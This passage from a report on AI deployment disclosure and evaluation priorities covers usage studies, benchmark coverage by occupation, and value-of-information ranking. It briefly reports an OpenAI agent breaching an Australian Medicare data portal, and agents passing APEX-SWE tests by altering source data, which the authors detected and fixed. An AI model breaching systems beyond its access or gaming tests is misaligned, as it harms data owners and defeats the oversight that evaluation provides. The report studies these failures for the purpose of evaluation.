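A zero in Anthropic's index can have other causes too. The index excludes tasks that an earlier study rated unsuitable for AI, even if people use Claude for them. People may also do a task with another company's model or with a specialized product, as many lawyers do. Only 7.6 percent of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to the index showed any use.

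Google's study of its Gemini chatbot, AI & Economy ATLAS, also sorts use by job task. Recent studies of OpenAI's ChatGPT sort use by work activity, as Microsoft's study does. An evaluator cannot simply add the four companies' figures together, because the companies count different things on different products. All four describe use in terms of work, so their studies may provide little information about activities such as seeking companionship.

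Companies publish these studies voluntarily and choose when to publish and how much detail to include. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition. The use of models after release was among the subjects developers disclosed least about that year. Outsiders can't collect this information because the conversations are on the companies' servers.

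### Incident and flaw reports

Registers and usage studies mostly describe normal operation. Incident reports describe harm that has happened or nearly happened, while flaw reports describe weaknesses that could cause harm. The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of AI failures, and anyone can read it. Some companies let users report bad answers directly to them, but those reports usually stay private.

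Raman and colleagues think such reports are most valuable when they oblige the deployer to fix the problem. They also warn that people can report only harm they notice. A job applicant may never learn that a tool misread her resume, so having few reported incidents does not show that a use is safe.

A useful flaw report needs enough detail for someone else to act on it, including the product, the model version, the setting and the steps that produced the failure. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a standard form for these reports, legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and a shared channel that passes each report to every affected company.

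Reports can arrive too late to be of much use. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Before September, the government had no reason to look for the same weakness in its other portals, and an evaluator choosing what to test would have had one less reason to examine how agents behave around government websites.

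An incident report should give separate dates for the event, its discovery and the notification of those affected. These dates show whether a long delay came before discovery, which calls for better monitoring, or after someone knew and did not pass the information on, which a legal deadline could address.

### Models that developers cannot observe

Usage studies also miss models that people download and run on their own computers. The developer never sees conversations with these models and may not know who has deployed them. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. According to The Record, their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

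The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They propose remedies that include barring the models from federal contract work. Nobody has a full list of where the models are used, which is a problem for evaluators even if the models are safe. Raman and colleagues ask developers to name their deployers, but this cannot solve the problem when a developer does not know who its deployers are.

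Two other parties could supply some of the information. A site that distributes models can count downloads, although one download may serve a million customers or none. A cloud company that runs a model for its clients can measure at least total traffic without reading the conversations. When a company runs a model on its own machines, only that company can say what the model is used for. Disclosure by deployers therefore matters more for downloadable models than for those that people reach through the developer's own service.

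### A minimal disclosure record

None of these sources gives the purpose of a use together with its volume, its results and the model version. A short standard record could include all four. The table shows an example for a fictional federal agency that uses an AI tool to screen job applicants.

| Field | Invented entry | Who supplies it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and deployer | Ranks applicants for office jobs at one agency | Agency | Public |
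| Product and model | Vendor's screening tool, built on a downloadable model; last updated in May | Vendor | Public; exact version for evaluators |
| Changes to the model | Fine-tuned on five years of the agency's past ratings | Vendor | Regulator and evaluators |
| Exposure | 120,000 applications a year | Agency | Public, as a range; regulator gets the exact number |
| Role in the decision | Officials read the records of the top 20 percent | Agency | Public |
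| Groups affected | Totals by age, sex and disability, from a voluntary survey | Agency unit separate from hiring | Approved auditors |
| Personal data | Keeps resumes for two years; does not use earlier applications | Agency and vendor | Public; applicants see their own data |
| Results | In a check of 500 low-ranked applications, staff would have advanced 30 | Agency | Public summary; details for evaluators |
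| Incidents | One: an update misread foreign degrees; dates of event, discovery and notice | Agency and vendor | Regulator at once; public after a fix |

Officials read only 24,000 applicants' records a year, so the tool in effect rejects the other 96,000 applicants without human review. The agency might describe this use as not high-impact because officials read records, but under OPM's guidance, the number left unread would be a reason to reconsider that label. The check of 500 low-ranked applications found that staff would have advanced 6 percent of them. If that rate held for all 96,000, the tool would reject about 5,760 people a year whom staff would have advanced.

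The federal inventory contains none of these numbers. It would list the vendor's name, the kind of output and perhaps the demographic variables the tool uses. If the agency had decided that the use was not high-impact, the agency would not have to say whether it had tested the tool.

The new record would also help an evaluator decide what to examine. The agency fine-tuned the model on past ratings, so the tool may have learned any bias in them. The survey could show whether older applicants are more likely to end up in the unread 80 percent. Because the model is downloadable, the evaluator could probably test both the original and the fine-tuned version to see where a bias came from.

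### Who should see what

The strongest commercial objection is to disclosing the list of customers. A competitor that knew which hospitals used a vendor's product, and how heavily, could try to win them over. Details of how a vendor modified a model may also reveal expensive work. Raman and colleagues accept that some of this information needs protection and suggest giving it to regulators or certification bodies, or sharing it with consent. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to hide a public agency's use of AI, or the purpose of a tool that its vendor already advertises.

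Privacy requires more care because a record can expose people even when it contains no names. If a clinic reports that its chatbot has three users who are not citizens, their colleagues may guess who they are. Minimum counts, like Anthropic's, reduce this risk. Raman and colleagues recommend that the unit collecting such data keep them separate from everyday operations and record only the characteristics it needs.

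Giving sensitive data to the government instead of the public can still put people at risk, since the government may be the threat. Raman and colleagues note that sharing their identities can endanger noncitizens and gay or transgender people, and that a coercive government could use demands for transparency to extend surveillance. The example therefore gives group data only to approved auditors, and only as totals, not individual answers. Where officials could force the auditors to hand over the data, it may be safer to collect none and test with invented applicants, though the results are less realistic.

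Disclosure is harder for a company with five employees, which would have to take someone off product work, than for a large developer that can assign a team to it. Raman and colleagues warn that heavy rules could strengthen the biggest companies. But an exemption based only on size would miss some dangerous uses, such as a small company's simple program that helps decide who receives an organ transplant.

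A better way to reduce the burden is to collect the same information only once. Suppose 200 clinics use one product, and a full record takes seven hours to complete, six of which concern the product itself. If each clinic completes the full record alone, the total is 1,400 hours. If the vendor completes its part once and each clinic spends one hour on the rest, the total falls to 206. Regulators could also accept a collective entry for harmless uses, as OMB does, and ask for the full record only where mistakes could seriously hurt someone.

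The main argument for making everything public is that outsiders often find what officials overlook. Raman and colleagues point to predictive policing systems that authorities suspended or changed after audits exposed racial disparities and caused an outcry. Tiered access would keep some of the evidence from the journalists and researchers who do such work. OMB's rule against withholding a whole entry to protect one detail could limit this loss. If the rule also applied to companies, people could at least see that a use exists and which fields are missing, and ask an evaluator with access to investigate.

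## How far current tests match current use

If evaluators tested AI mainly on what people use it for, benchmark subjects would roughly match those uses. The most detailed check so far compares benchmarks with jobs, but it covers only benchmarks for agents.

### Mapping agent benchmarks to occupations

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. Each benchmark had to place the system in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of its tasks had to resemble real work. The researchers compared these tasks with the 1,016 US occupations in O*NET, the database that Microsoft also used to sort its chatbot conversations:

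1. They built two classifications from O*NET. One divides work into 23 job families, such as legal or management, and then into occupations and tasks. The other divides it by skill and ends in 41 work activities, such as "getting information".
2. They cut the largest benchmarks down by drawing tasks in small batches until new batches covered almost nothing new. This left 10,288 tasks.
3. A language model, GPT-5, read each task and listed every job family and activity that it involved.
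4. They compared the number of tasks in each family with the number of US workers in it and with those workers' total pay.
5. Another language model labeled the tasks of each occupation as digital or physical, which gave the share of each family's work that people do on computers.

GPT-5 matched 91.2 percent of the tasks to a valid job family and 95.5 percent to a valid activity. When people checked 90 of the results, agreement was about 90 percent. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to either media or computing. Such errors make the boundary of the computing category less precise, but they are too few to explain the results.

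Computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 percent of US workers, have by far the most test examples. Other fields that rely heavily on computers have very few.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The percentages are out of 19,179 examples, apparently because a task counts once for every family it fits. Legal work therefore appears in roughly 60 examples across all 43 benchmarks.

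Benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. The benchmarks include little interaction with other people, although most jobs require it.

A larger benchmark may not cover more kinds of work. GDPval, OpenAI's set of 220 professional tasks, covers 11 of the 23 job families, while the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena cover six. The tests in neglected fields also tend to be simple. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by counting the smallest meaningful steps in records of agents at work. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had no more than six steps, so a field may have tests but none that resemble a long assignment.

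Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to benchmark designers' preference for convenient tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Their count gives no extra weight to a benchmark that every developer reports, and it leaves out older tests that ask for a single answer, some of which cover parts of the missing fields. It also includes only two robotics benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about physical work.

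### A wider set of public benchmarks

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) maps 452 public benchmarks, many of them single-answer, to the same 41 work activities. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, wanted to help banks find suitable models. Only 24 of the activities had any benchmark, though "processing information" and "making decisions and solving problems" had more than 300 each. The 17 with none were physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching, staffing and resolving conflicts.

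By contrast, the agent benchmarks covered 35 of the 41 activities, or 85.4 percent. The methods differ enough to explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to credit every activity found in a single task, while Hudson classified each benchmark as a whole, by hand, according to what it mainly measures. Wang and colleagues also included benchmarks for social and physical tasks.

Even 24 may be too high, because nine of the 21 benchmarks Hudson lists under "assisting and caring for others" are versions of MMLU, a knowledge test. A model with a good MMLU score may know some medicine, but the score is little evidence of how the model treats a frightened patient. Hudson calls the mapping a candidate that others should check.

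### What developers leave out

Tests can also miss a model's effects on society. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each subject 0 if the source did not mention it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

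Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, and outside evaluations 2.64. The method exaggerates this difference, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on these subjects, while a developer's report counted even if it covered none of them. The scores also measure detail, so a thorough description of a bad test could earn a 3.

The omissions matter most when outsiders cannot get the missing information themselves. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how much energy it used for training or what it paid its data workers. Just 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned those workers' conditions. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, even though earlier reports had shown it was feasible. Reporting on bias also declined but recovered in the third quarter of 2025, while environmental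 reporting stayed low.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One said companies avoid the topic of environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Another said evaluations went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were required by regulation. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the two accounts fit the pattern in the reports.

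Outside evaluators mostly study American models, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues think this is because those models are popular, but they could not check this properly, since developers rarely publish reliable usage figures for closed models.

### Possible use and actual use

Wang and colleagues compare tests with employment, which shows where people might use AI. Usage data show that much actual use is also in computing. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) put computing at about 30 percent of Claude use but only 4 percent of US employment. Wang and colleagues put computing's share of employment at 7.6 percent using the same official statistics, so the two teams probably grouped or weighted occupations differently.

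Benchmark sizes roughly indicate computing's share of agent tests. The eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues class as software engineering contain 34 percent of all 72,342 tasks and 25 percent of the sample. The true share may be higher, because some science and office benchmarks also involve programming. However, some tasks in the eight fit other fields.

Use of ChatGPT's consumer service looks very different. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5 percent of requests in July 2024 to 4.6 percent in September 2026. For work requests alone, OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) gives figures for 165 activities in nearly 100 countries. In France, legal and regulatory advice made up 4.2 percent of classified work messages in the third quarter of 2026 and programming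 2.8 percent, according to Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026).

| Field | Agent tests | US employment | Claude use | ChatGPT consumer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Roughly 25 to 34% | 4 or 7.6% | About 30% | 4.6% of all requests |
| Management | 1.4% | 7% | 4% | No matching category |
| Legal | 0.3% | – | – | 4.2% of French work messages |

Computing's share of tests is close to its share of Claude use, but at least three times its share of employment and at least five times its share of consumer ChatGPT use.

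Computing's share of use across both services depends on how much each is used. If nine-tenths of all use followed the ChatGPT pattern and one-tenth the Claude pattern, computing would make up about 7 percent of the total. With an even split, it would make up about 17 percent.

The ChatGPT figure also understates programming use across OpenAI, because it excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. Some programmers may have switched from the chatbot to Codex. Anthropic has seen a similar shift. Computing tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on its Claude.ai website in February 2026, according to its March report. PPC Land reports that since August 2025, computing's share had fallen by 18 percent on the website and risen by 14 percent in the service that lets other software call Claude.

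The 43 benchmarks test agents, so the fairest comparison is with the use of agents. Codex produced 64 percent of the text that OpenAI's business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI detecta una brecha creciente en el uso empresarial de agentes* (2026). Codex's share of the work may be smaller, because agents write far more per task than chatbots, and some of what it does isn't programming. Still, the figure suggests that tests of coding agents cover a substantial part of business use.

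Agents are also spreading to fields with few tests. Diario TI reports that since February, the number of business users of Codex has grown 108-fold in legal work and fivefold among engineers. The legal figure may be so high because few people in legal work used Codex at the start. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) also found that Codex use grew fastest outside software development in the first half of the year. Tests that matched agent use in January may therefore have matched it less well by summer.

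Management is underrepresented in tests even when compared with usage instead of employment. Its share of tests is a fifth of its share of employment and about a third of its share of Claude use. Managers made up 23 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other work. Counting managers rather than management tasks would therefore exaggerate the need for management tests. But low use could also mean that the models are not yet good at management, which a test could help establish.

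Legal advice was 14 times as common among work-related ChatGPT messages in France as legal work was among the test examples. The two categories do not match exactly, since many people who ask ChatGPT a legal question at work are not lawyers, and France may be unusual. Even so, legal work would have to be several times as common in the tests to reach a similar share.

Benchmarks' emphasis on getting information looks more reasonable when compared with how people use AI. An activity of the same name made up 9.9 percent of American work messages to ChatGPT in the third quarter, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). That is about three times its share of employment.

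Rijo reports that only 32.2 percent of consumer ChatGPT requests in September were work-related. The largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests, was practical guidance, which includes tutoring and questions about health and fitness. A comparison of tests with occupations can easily leave out uses outside work, even those that affect many people.

### Mismatches within a field

A field can have many tests that still miss much of the work people do. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compares two sets of tasks for the command line, where programmers control a computer by typing instructions. It drew 1,530 tasks from real work, and experts wrote the other 241 for Terminal-Bench, a popular benchmark. Terminal-Bench severely underrepresented everyday jobs such as managing cloud servers and setting up automatic software releases. A programmer choosing an agent for these jobs would learn less from its Terminal-Bench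 score than one might expect from the large number of coding tests.

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds a similar problem with questions about the climate. Benchmarks mostly test science and the recall of facts, while users more often want broader, practical knowledge with a structured explanation. Counting tests by field would not detect this mismatch, because it occurs within a single field. The user questions come from people who agreed to share their conversations, which were mostly in English, so they may not represent all users.

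### Can coding tests stand in for others?

Evaluators can reasonably defend testing coding more than its share of use would justify. A program can check another program in seconds, so evaluators can use thousands of tasks and repeat the runs, whereas testing a legal assistant requires lawyers to decide what a good answer is. Wang and colleagues also note that software is a tool for many other kinds of work, so an agent that programs well may be able to automate a budget or analyze a contract database. If coding scores also predicted performance in other fields, a few coding tests could replace many that are more expensive to run.

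However, cheap scoring can be unreliable. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined all 25 public tasks in one part of the software benchmark APEX-SWE. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one task, an agent must write a script that uploads a list of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list, so an agent could upload invented users and get full marks.

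This shows that the tests have a loophole but not how often agents exploit it. Hua and colleagues caught three altered scripts for the upload task by adding one check. Coding tests can therefore stay cheap to run after they are fixed, though someone has to find the loopholes first.

The evidence is mixed on whether doing well on one test predicts doing well on another. Hudson notes that a model that reasons well in general also tends to do well on specialized reasoning, but found that the order of the best models varied substantially between areas of banking. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks, including coding and medicine, and found that different models succeed on different questions, which an average score can hide. Wang and colleagues found that agents did well on self-contained activities but struggled to coordinate with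 others, an ability that most coding tests do not require.

None of these studies directly measures how well a coding score predicts performance in law or management. Even if coding and legal scores had a fairly strong correlation of 0.7, coding scores would account for only 49 percent (0.7²) of the variation in legal scores. The correlation would probably be weaker among the few leading models a buyer is considering, because their coding scores are close together.

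A correlation also helps only to compare models. A law firm might use it to judge which of two models is likely to do better on contracts, but not whether either is good enough to use. A model that writes excellent code could still invent a court case, and a coding test would not reveal that. Hudson therefore recommends using public benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, then running a purpose-built evaluation of the models on it.

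## From deployment information to a ranked list of evaluations

Purpose-built evaluations like those Hudson recommends are expensive, and an institution that serves many deployers can run only a few at a time. Information about deployment can help it put them in order:

1. List the uses of AI within the institution's remit, and the decision that a test of each could change.
2. For each use, estimate the exposure, the harm a faulty system would do and the chance that the system is faulty.
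3. Rank the tests by value of information per dollar of cost. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to make a better decision after a test than before it.
4. Choose test items from each kind of case, taking more where the result is both important and uncertain.
5. Weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs.
6. Repeat the exercise when new disclosures or new versions change the estimates.

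The examples below illustrate these steps with invented figures. The methods come from standard decision theory and sampling theory, and medical researchers already use value-of-information analysis to choose between studies.

### Which uses belong on the list

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform before they design the test. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help people attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about software developers who work at these sites. These developers can already program and know their target, so there is little point in testing whether the AI can help with either. It is more useful to test whether the AI helps them move from one computer to another inside the network.

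The evaluator then sets a threshold, such as an attack that standard security software would probably not detect. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold in advance, because a dispute after the test could leave the official with no clear answer.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that some uses don't need independent evaluation, because the developer's own testing, or proof that it follows its sector's existing rules, can be enough. They want lawmakers to set the criteria for independent evaluation and evaluators to apply them, so that evaluators cannot favor the risks that interest them most. Their criteria include those described at the start, as well as the use of sensitive data and how autonomously the system acts.

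Raman and colleagues suggest four dimensions: severity, voluntariness (whether people can avoid or contest the system), scale, and the distribution of harm between groups. They reject any single threshold, such as the computing power used in training, because even a simple statistical formula can discriminate severely in lending or hiring. They are also skeptical of exempting systems that a person oversees, as New York City's hiring law did, because studies have found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

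Most of these criteria can enter the ranking as estimates.

| Criterion | How it can enter the ranking |
|---|---|
| Scale | The number of cases a year |
| Severity and reversibility | The harm per case if the system is faulty |
| Voluntariness and the chance to contest a decision | More harm per case where people have no way out |
| Autonomy | A higher chance that an error takes effect before anyone notices it |
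| Existing oversight | A lower value for the test if someone else would find the fault anyway |
| Sensitive data | An additional harm, such as a leak |
| Distribution and vulnerability | A separate calculation for each group |

### What a test is worth

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to quantify the benefit of a study. The analyst calculates how much better the decision would turn out per person, on average, with the new evidence. They then multiply this by the number of people the decision will affect to get the total value, and subtract the cost of the study to get its net benefit.

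Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses treatments for the health service, has promoted the approach since the early 2000s. *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015) compares it with ranking diseases by the suffering they cause. That ranking can show which areas are neglected, but not which study would help. Ranking AI systems by exposure has the same weakness.

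Suppose a deployer must decide whether to use a system for a year. Let N be the number of cases, b the benefit per case, h the harm per case if the system is faulty, and p the chance that it is faulty. A sound system does no harm. If h is no greater than b, even a faulty system is worth using, so a test cannot change the decision and is worth nothing. Otherwise, a perfect test, one that always reveals a fault, is worth

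N × min[p(h − b), (1 − p)b]

A deployer that would have used the system untested gains p(h − b) per case from the test, because it avoids the loss from a faulty system. A deployer that would have rejected the system gains (1 − p)b per case, because it can now use a sound system. The smaller gain always goes to the deployer that would have made the better choice without a test.

| Use | Cases a year | Benefit per case | Harm per case if faulty | Chance of a fault | Value of a perfect test |
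|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 100 million | $0.10 | $0.02 | Any | $0 |
| Screening job applicants | 1 million | $5 | $30 | 10% | $2.5 million |
| Answering patients' messages | 200,000 | $10 | $100 | 30% | $1.4 million |

Email drafting has by far the most exposure, but a faulty email tool would still be worth $0.08 per email, so nobody would stop using it. The hiring tool is worth $2 per application on average ($5 minus 10 percent of $30), so employers would use it untested. A perfect test would spare them a $25 loss in the 10 percent of cases where the tool is faulty, an average gain of $2.50 per application.

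The patient message tool loses $20 per message on average, so clinics should not use it untested. A perfect test would have a 70 percent chance of clearing the tool, and clinics would then gain $10 per message by using it. The test is therefore worth $7 per message, or $1.4 million in total.

Now suppose disclosure shows that the tool would handle 2 million messages instead of 200,000. The test is then worth $14 million and moves from second place to first. An evaluator without that figure would have tested the hiring tool first and might never have reached the other one.

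Ranking by expected harm would have put patient messages first from the beginning, at $6 million a year compared with $3 million for hiring. But clinics can avoid that harm without a test by not using the tool. If they already use it and would continue without a test, a perfect test would save them $90 per message in the 30 percent of cases where the tool is faulty. The test would be worth $5.4 million even at 200,000 messages. The evaluator therefore needs to know what deployers will do if nobody tests the system, and a register listing the tool as already in use is good evidence.

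### Tests that miss faults

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose each test detects 80 percent of faulty systems and wrongly fails 5 percent of sound ones. Testing the hiring tool costs $100,000. Testing the patient message tool costs twice as much, because clinicians have to mark the answers.

| Use | Value of a perfect test | Value of the real test | Cost | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
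| Screening job applicants | $2.5 million | $1.8 million | $100,000 | $18 |
| Patients' messages, 200,000 a year | $1.4 million | $0.25 million | $200,000 | $1.25 |
| Patients' messages, 2 million a year | $14 million | $2.5 million | $200,000 | $12.50 |

The hiring test keeps about 70 percent of its value, but the patient message test keeps only 18 percent. When the patient message test misses a fault, clinics start using a tool that loses $90 per message. If the test detected 75 percent of faulty systems instead of 80, clinics would not start using the tool even after a pass, so the test would be worthless.

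With 2 million messages, the patient message test is still worth more in total, but the hiring test is worth more per dollar. An evaluator should start with the hiring test if it can afford only one, and run both if it can afford to, since each is worth much more than it costs. It might do even better to improve the patient message test first, because raising that test's detection rate from 80 to 95 percent would increase its value from $2.5 million to $10.6 million.

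*The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* uses this kind of calculation to consider whether to enroll another 1,267 patients in a medical trial, at a cost of £2.37 million. Better evidence on clinical outcomes would be worth £249.15 per patient. With 79,877 eligible patients over ten years, the trial's net value would be £17.2 million. If the trial also collected data on costs and quality of life, its net value would rise to £241.5 million.

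A smaller trial, with 840 patients, would be worth slightly more because it would cost less. In this case, what to measure mattered far more than how many patients to include. An AI evaluator might likewise learn more from following what happens to a few hundred rejected applicants than from adding thousands of synthetic resumes.

### Findings that expire or change nothing

Jackson and colleagues count everyone the decision will affect, now and in the future. For AI, that period can be short because a finding applies only to the version tested. If the vendor replaces the hiring tool three months after the test, the result will have guided 250,000 decisions instead of a million, and a perfect test would be worth $625,000. But one test can inform every employer that uses the same product, so the evaluator should count applicants at every employer where the result applies.

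*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an evaluation program has value only if its findings lead to repairs that would not otherwise have been made. In the deployment it examines, findings arrived every two weeks, but the company changed the live system only three times in five months. This suggests that the company lacked repairs more than information, although it may have saved up its changes for a few large releases. Either way, monthly tests might have been nearly as useful as fortnightly ones. Before funding a test, a shared institution could find out who will act on a bad result and how soon.

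### When the inputs are guesses

The obvious objection to this method is that it gives a false impression of precision. Nobody knows whether a wrongly rejected job applicant loses $30, or whether a new tool has a 10 percent chance of being faulty. Minelli and Baio acknowledge that the results depend on modeling choices, including whose costs to count.

The choice of whose losses to count can decide whether a test appears worthwhile. Suppose only $4 of the $30 harm from the hiring tool falls on the employer and applicants bear the rest. The employer gains $5 per application and loses at most $4, so it would use the tool whatever the test showed, and the test is worth nothing to it. But the same test is worth $2.5 million when everyone's losses count. This is a strong argument for shared funding, because an employer that considers only its own costs would never pay for the test.

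Evaluators can often manage without precise inputs. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* describes a simple method for cases where good estimates are unavailable, which is to find the assumptions under which a study would be worthwhile and then judge whether they are plausible. In the hiring example, the $100,000 test pays for itself if the chance of a fault is between about 2 and 48 percent. Two experts who estimate that chance at 5 and 30 percent can therefore agree to run the test without settling their disagreement.

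The evaluator can also work with an uncertain exposure figure, because the value of a test is proportional to the number of cases. If 200,000 and 2 million patient messages seem equally likely, the evaluator can use the average, 1.1 million, which would make a perfect test worth $7.7 million. However, a vendor that wants to avoid testing has a reason to report a low figure or none. The evaluator could assume the highest plausible exposure for any vendor that refuses to disclose, which would give vendors with few users a reason to disclose.

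The distribution of harm is harder to include. A dollar total counts a loss the same whoever suffers it, so a test that protects many people from small losses can outrank one that protects a few vulnerable people from large ones. An institution could give more weight to harm to certain groups or reserve part of its budget for them. Both are political choices, so there is a good case for leaving them to lawmakers. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise have lawmakers set the criteria for independent evaluation.

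### Dividing test items between kinds of cases

After choosing a system to test, the evaluator must decide how many items to take from each kind of case. Suppose one use makes up 10 percent of a system's traffic, and the system fails on 20 percent of those cases but only 1 percent of all others. In a test of 1,000 items, a sample proportional to traffic would include only 100 from the difficult use.

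A standard rule called Neyman allocation gives a more precise overall estimate. It sets the number of items nᵢ for each kind of case as

nᵢ ∝ wᵢσᵢ

where wᵢ is its share of the traffic and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its results, which is √[f(1 − f)] for a failure rate f. This gives 0.40 for the difficult use and about 0.10 for the rest. Multiplied by their shares of traffic, the figures become 0.040 and 0.090, so the difficult use should get 31 percent of the items.

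The standard error of the overall failure rate then falls from 0.50 to 0.41 percentage points. A sample drawn in proportion to traffic would need about 1,480 items to be as precise. The standard error for the difficult use falls by more, from 4 to 2.3 percentage points.

If failures in the difficult use did ten times as much harm, an evaluator who wanted to estimate total harm would multiply that use's figure by ten. The difficult use would then get about 82 percent of the items.

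The rule requires a rough estimate of the failure rates before the test, which a small pilot can provide. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use a cheaper model, which answers every question ten times. They sort the questions into five groups by how much its answers differ in meaning, and select a larger share of the questions from the groups where its answers were less consistent. They then run the stronger model on the selected questions and have its answers marked.

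On four benchmarks, this method needed 22.9 percent fewer marked answers on average to be as precise as simple random sampling. Liu and colleagues limit how much the method can favor difficult questions. With the setting they chose, relative to its size, no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many items as any other. The benchmarks all had answers a program could check, so the savings may differ for open-ended work such as replying to patients.

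*TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the allocation after each result, but recommends that evaluators still set a minimum number of items for every group and publish how many each one got. If a system fails 5 percent of the time for one group of users, a pilot of 20 items has a 36 percent chance of finding no failures, and a rule without a minimum might then stop testing that group. Minimums can also protect small groups that Raman and colleagues' distribution criterion is meant to cover, since a group with 1 percent of the traffic has little effect on the overall average.

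### Weighting the results

An evaluator who takes extra items from difficult cases must correct for this when reporting the result. In the example, the system would fail about 69 of the 1,000 items, or 6.9 percent. This is higher than the 2.9 percent failure rate in real use because difficult cases make up 31 percent of the test but only 10 percent of the traffic. Liu and colleagues correct for this by weighting each group's average by its share of all cases, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals.

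The same weighting can change which of two models looks better.

| | Coding score | Health score | Average if use is 80% coding, 20% health | Average if use is 30% coding, 70% health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 84 | 69 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Model A wins when coding makes up more than two-thirds of use, and model B wins below that. A buyer therefore only needs to know whether its coding share is above or below two-thirds, not the exact figure. A leaderboard that averages the two scores equally also weights them, at one half each, even if its designers never thought about who would use the models.

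Weighting by traffic treats every failure as equally serious. Suppose 80 percent of use is coding and 20 percent is health, but a failure in health does ten times as much harm as one in coding. Weighting by harm as well as traffic gives coding about 29 percent and health 71 percent, and model B then scores higher. A company that mostly writes software might reasonably prefer the traffic weights, while a regulator might prefer the harm weights. The evaluator can serve both by publishing separate scores for coding and health.

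A weighted average only works if the scores are comparable. If 80 on the health test means doctors approved 80 percent of answers, while 80 on the coding test is a rank among other models, the average has no clear meaning. A good average can also hide an unacceptable score. A hospital that needs at least 75 in health should reject model A regardless of the weights.

### Tests built from recorded use

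If evaluators draw test items at random from real conversations, each kind of case appears about as often as it does in use, and the results need no further weighting. OpenAI has developed such a method, called deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages that people sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

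1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. A grading model checks the answers for each known kind, which gives a predicted rate.
5. After the release, the same grading model checks real conversations, and the researchers compare the actual rates with their predictions.

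In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI applied its simulation method to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the actual rates. The median error across several models was a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, an error of that size would mean predicting about 7 or 15.

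The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content, such as extremist or sexual material, would become more or less common with a new model. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

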